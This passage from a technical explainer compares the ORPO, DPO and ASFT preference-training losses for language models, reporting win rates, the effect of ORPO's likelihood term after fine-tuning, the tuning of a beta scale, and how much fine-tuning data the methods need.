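ORPO also made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. For Phi-2, their average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The factor $1/(1-\bar p)$ could contribute to this, since it weights preferred responses most heavily when they are already likely. Repeated training on the same answers could have the same effect.

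### What happens after separate fine-tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the controls that the original experiments lacked. In every run, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the preferred responses for fine-tuning and the pairs for preference training. They tuned each method separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Loss | Win rate |
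|---|---|---|
| Base | Likelihood of the preferred responses | 6.7% |
| Base | ORPO with both terms | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO with both terms | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO's comparison term only | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4% |

The first two rows show that imitation does not explain all of ORPO's success, since adding the comparisons more than doubled the win rate. The best $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ in these one-stage runs was 1, whereas Hong and colleagues used 0.25 or less. Because 1 was the largest of the four values tried, an even larger weight on the comparisons might have worked better.

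The next two rows are a direct test of the likelihood term. When training started from a fine-tuned model, removing the term raised the win rate by 10.7 points. That model had already learned from these responses, so the term mainly kept the policy close to their frequencies and prevented most of the improvement available from the comparisons.

This seems to contradict the Iterative RPO experiments, where the likelihood term helped even after fine-tuning on the same solutions. The weights may explain the difference. In Iterative RPO, the likelihood term initially had much less influence than the DPO term, whereas the two terms in ORPO have similar influence even at $\lambda_{\text{OR}}=1$. The tasks also differ, since the Iterative RPO experiments used mathematics and these used chat. The most useful next test would be to give the likelihood term a much smaller weight after fine-tuning, which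 Gorbatovski and colleagues did not report.

They also added an adjustable scale $\beta$ to ORPO's comparison term, replacing $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(\beta z)$. Tuning $\beta$ raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate by another 3.5 points when UltraChat was used for fine-tuning. In a joint likelihood, $\beta$ would describe how consistently people write compared with how consistently they judge, so it should not depend on the network. However, the best value for the same UltraFeedback pairs was 0.2 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that $\beta$ mainly controls optimization.

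With separate fine-tuning and a tuned $\beta$, using odds in the loss instead of DPO's ratio to a reference policy made little difference. ORPO scored 20.9% and DPO 19.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with overlapping confidence intervals. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% with either method. ORPO's good results therefore do not seem to come from the odds themselves.

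Whether a loss compares the two responses or scores each separately mattered more. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) uses the same odds as ORPO, but its preference term is $-\log\bar p_w-\log(1-\bar p_l)$, which treats every preferred response as valid and every rejected one as invalid. In the table's setting, this term scored 16.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 24.1% for ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses of this kind waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which has no effect in the Bradley-Terry model. The result is also evidence against treating preference labels as absolute judgments of each response.

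Fine-tuning on 5% to 10% of UltraChat, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues, was enough for each method to reach at least 95% of its full-dataset score. With less data than that, DPO and another method that uses a reference policy did better than ORPO.
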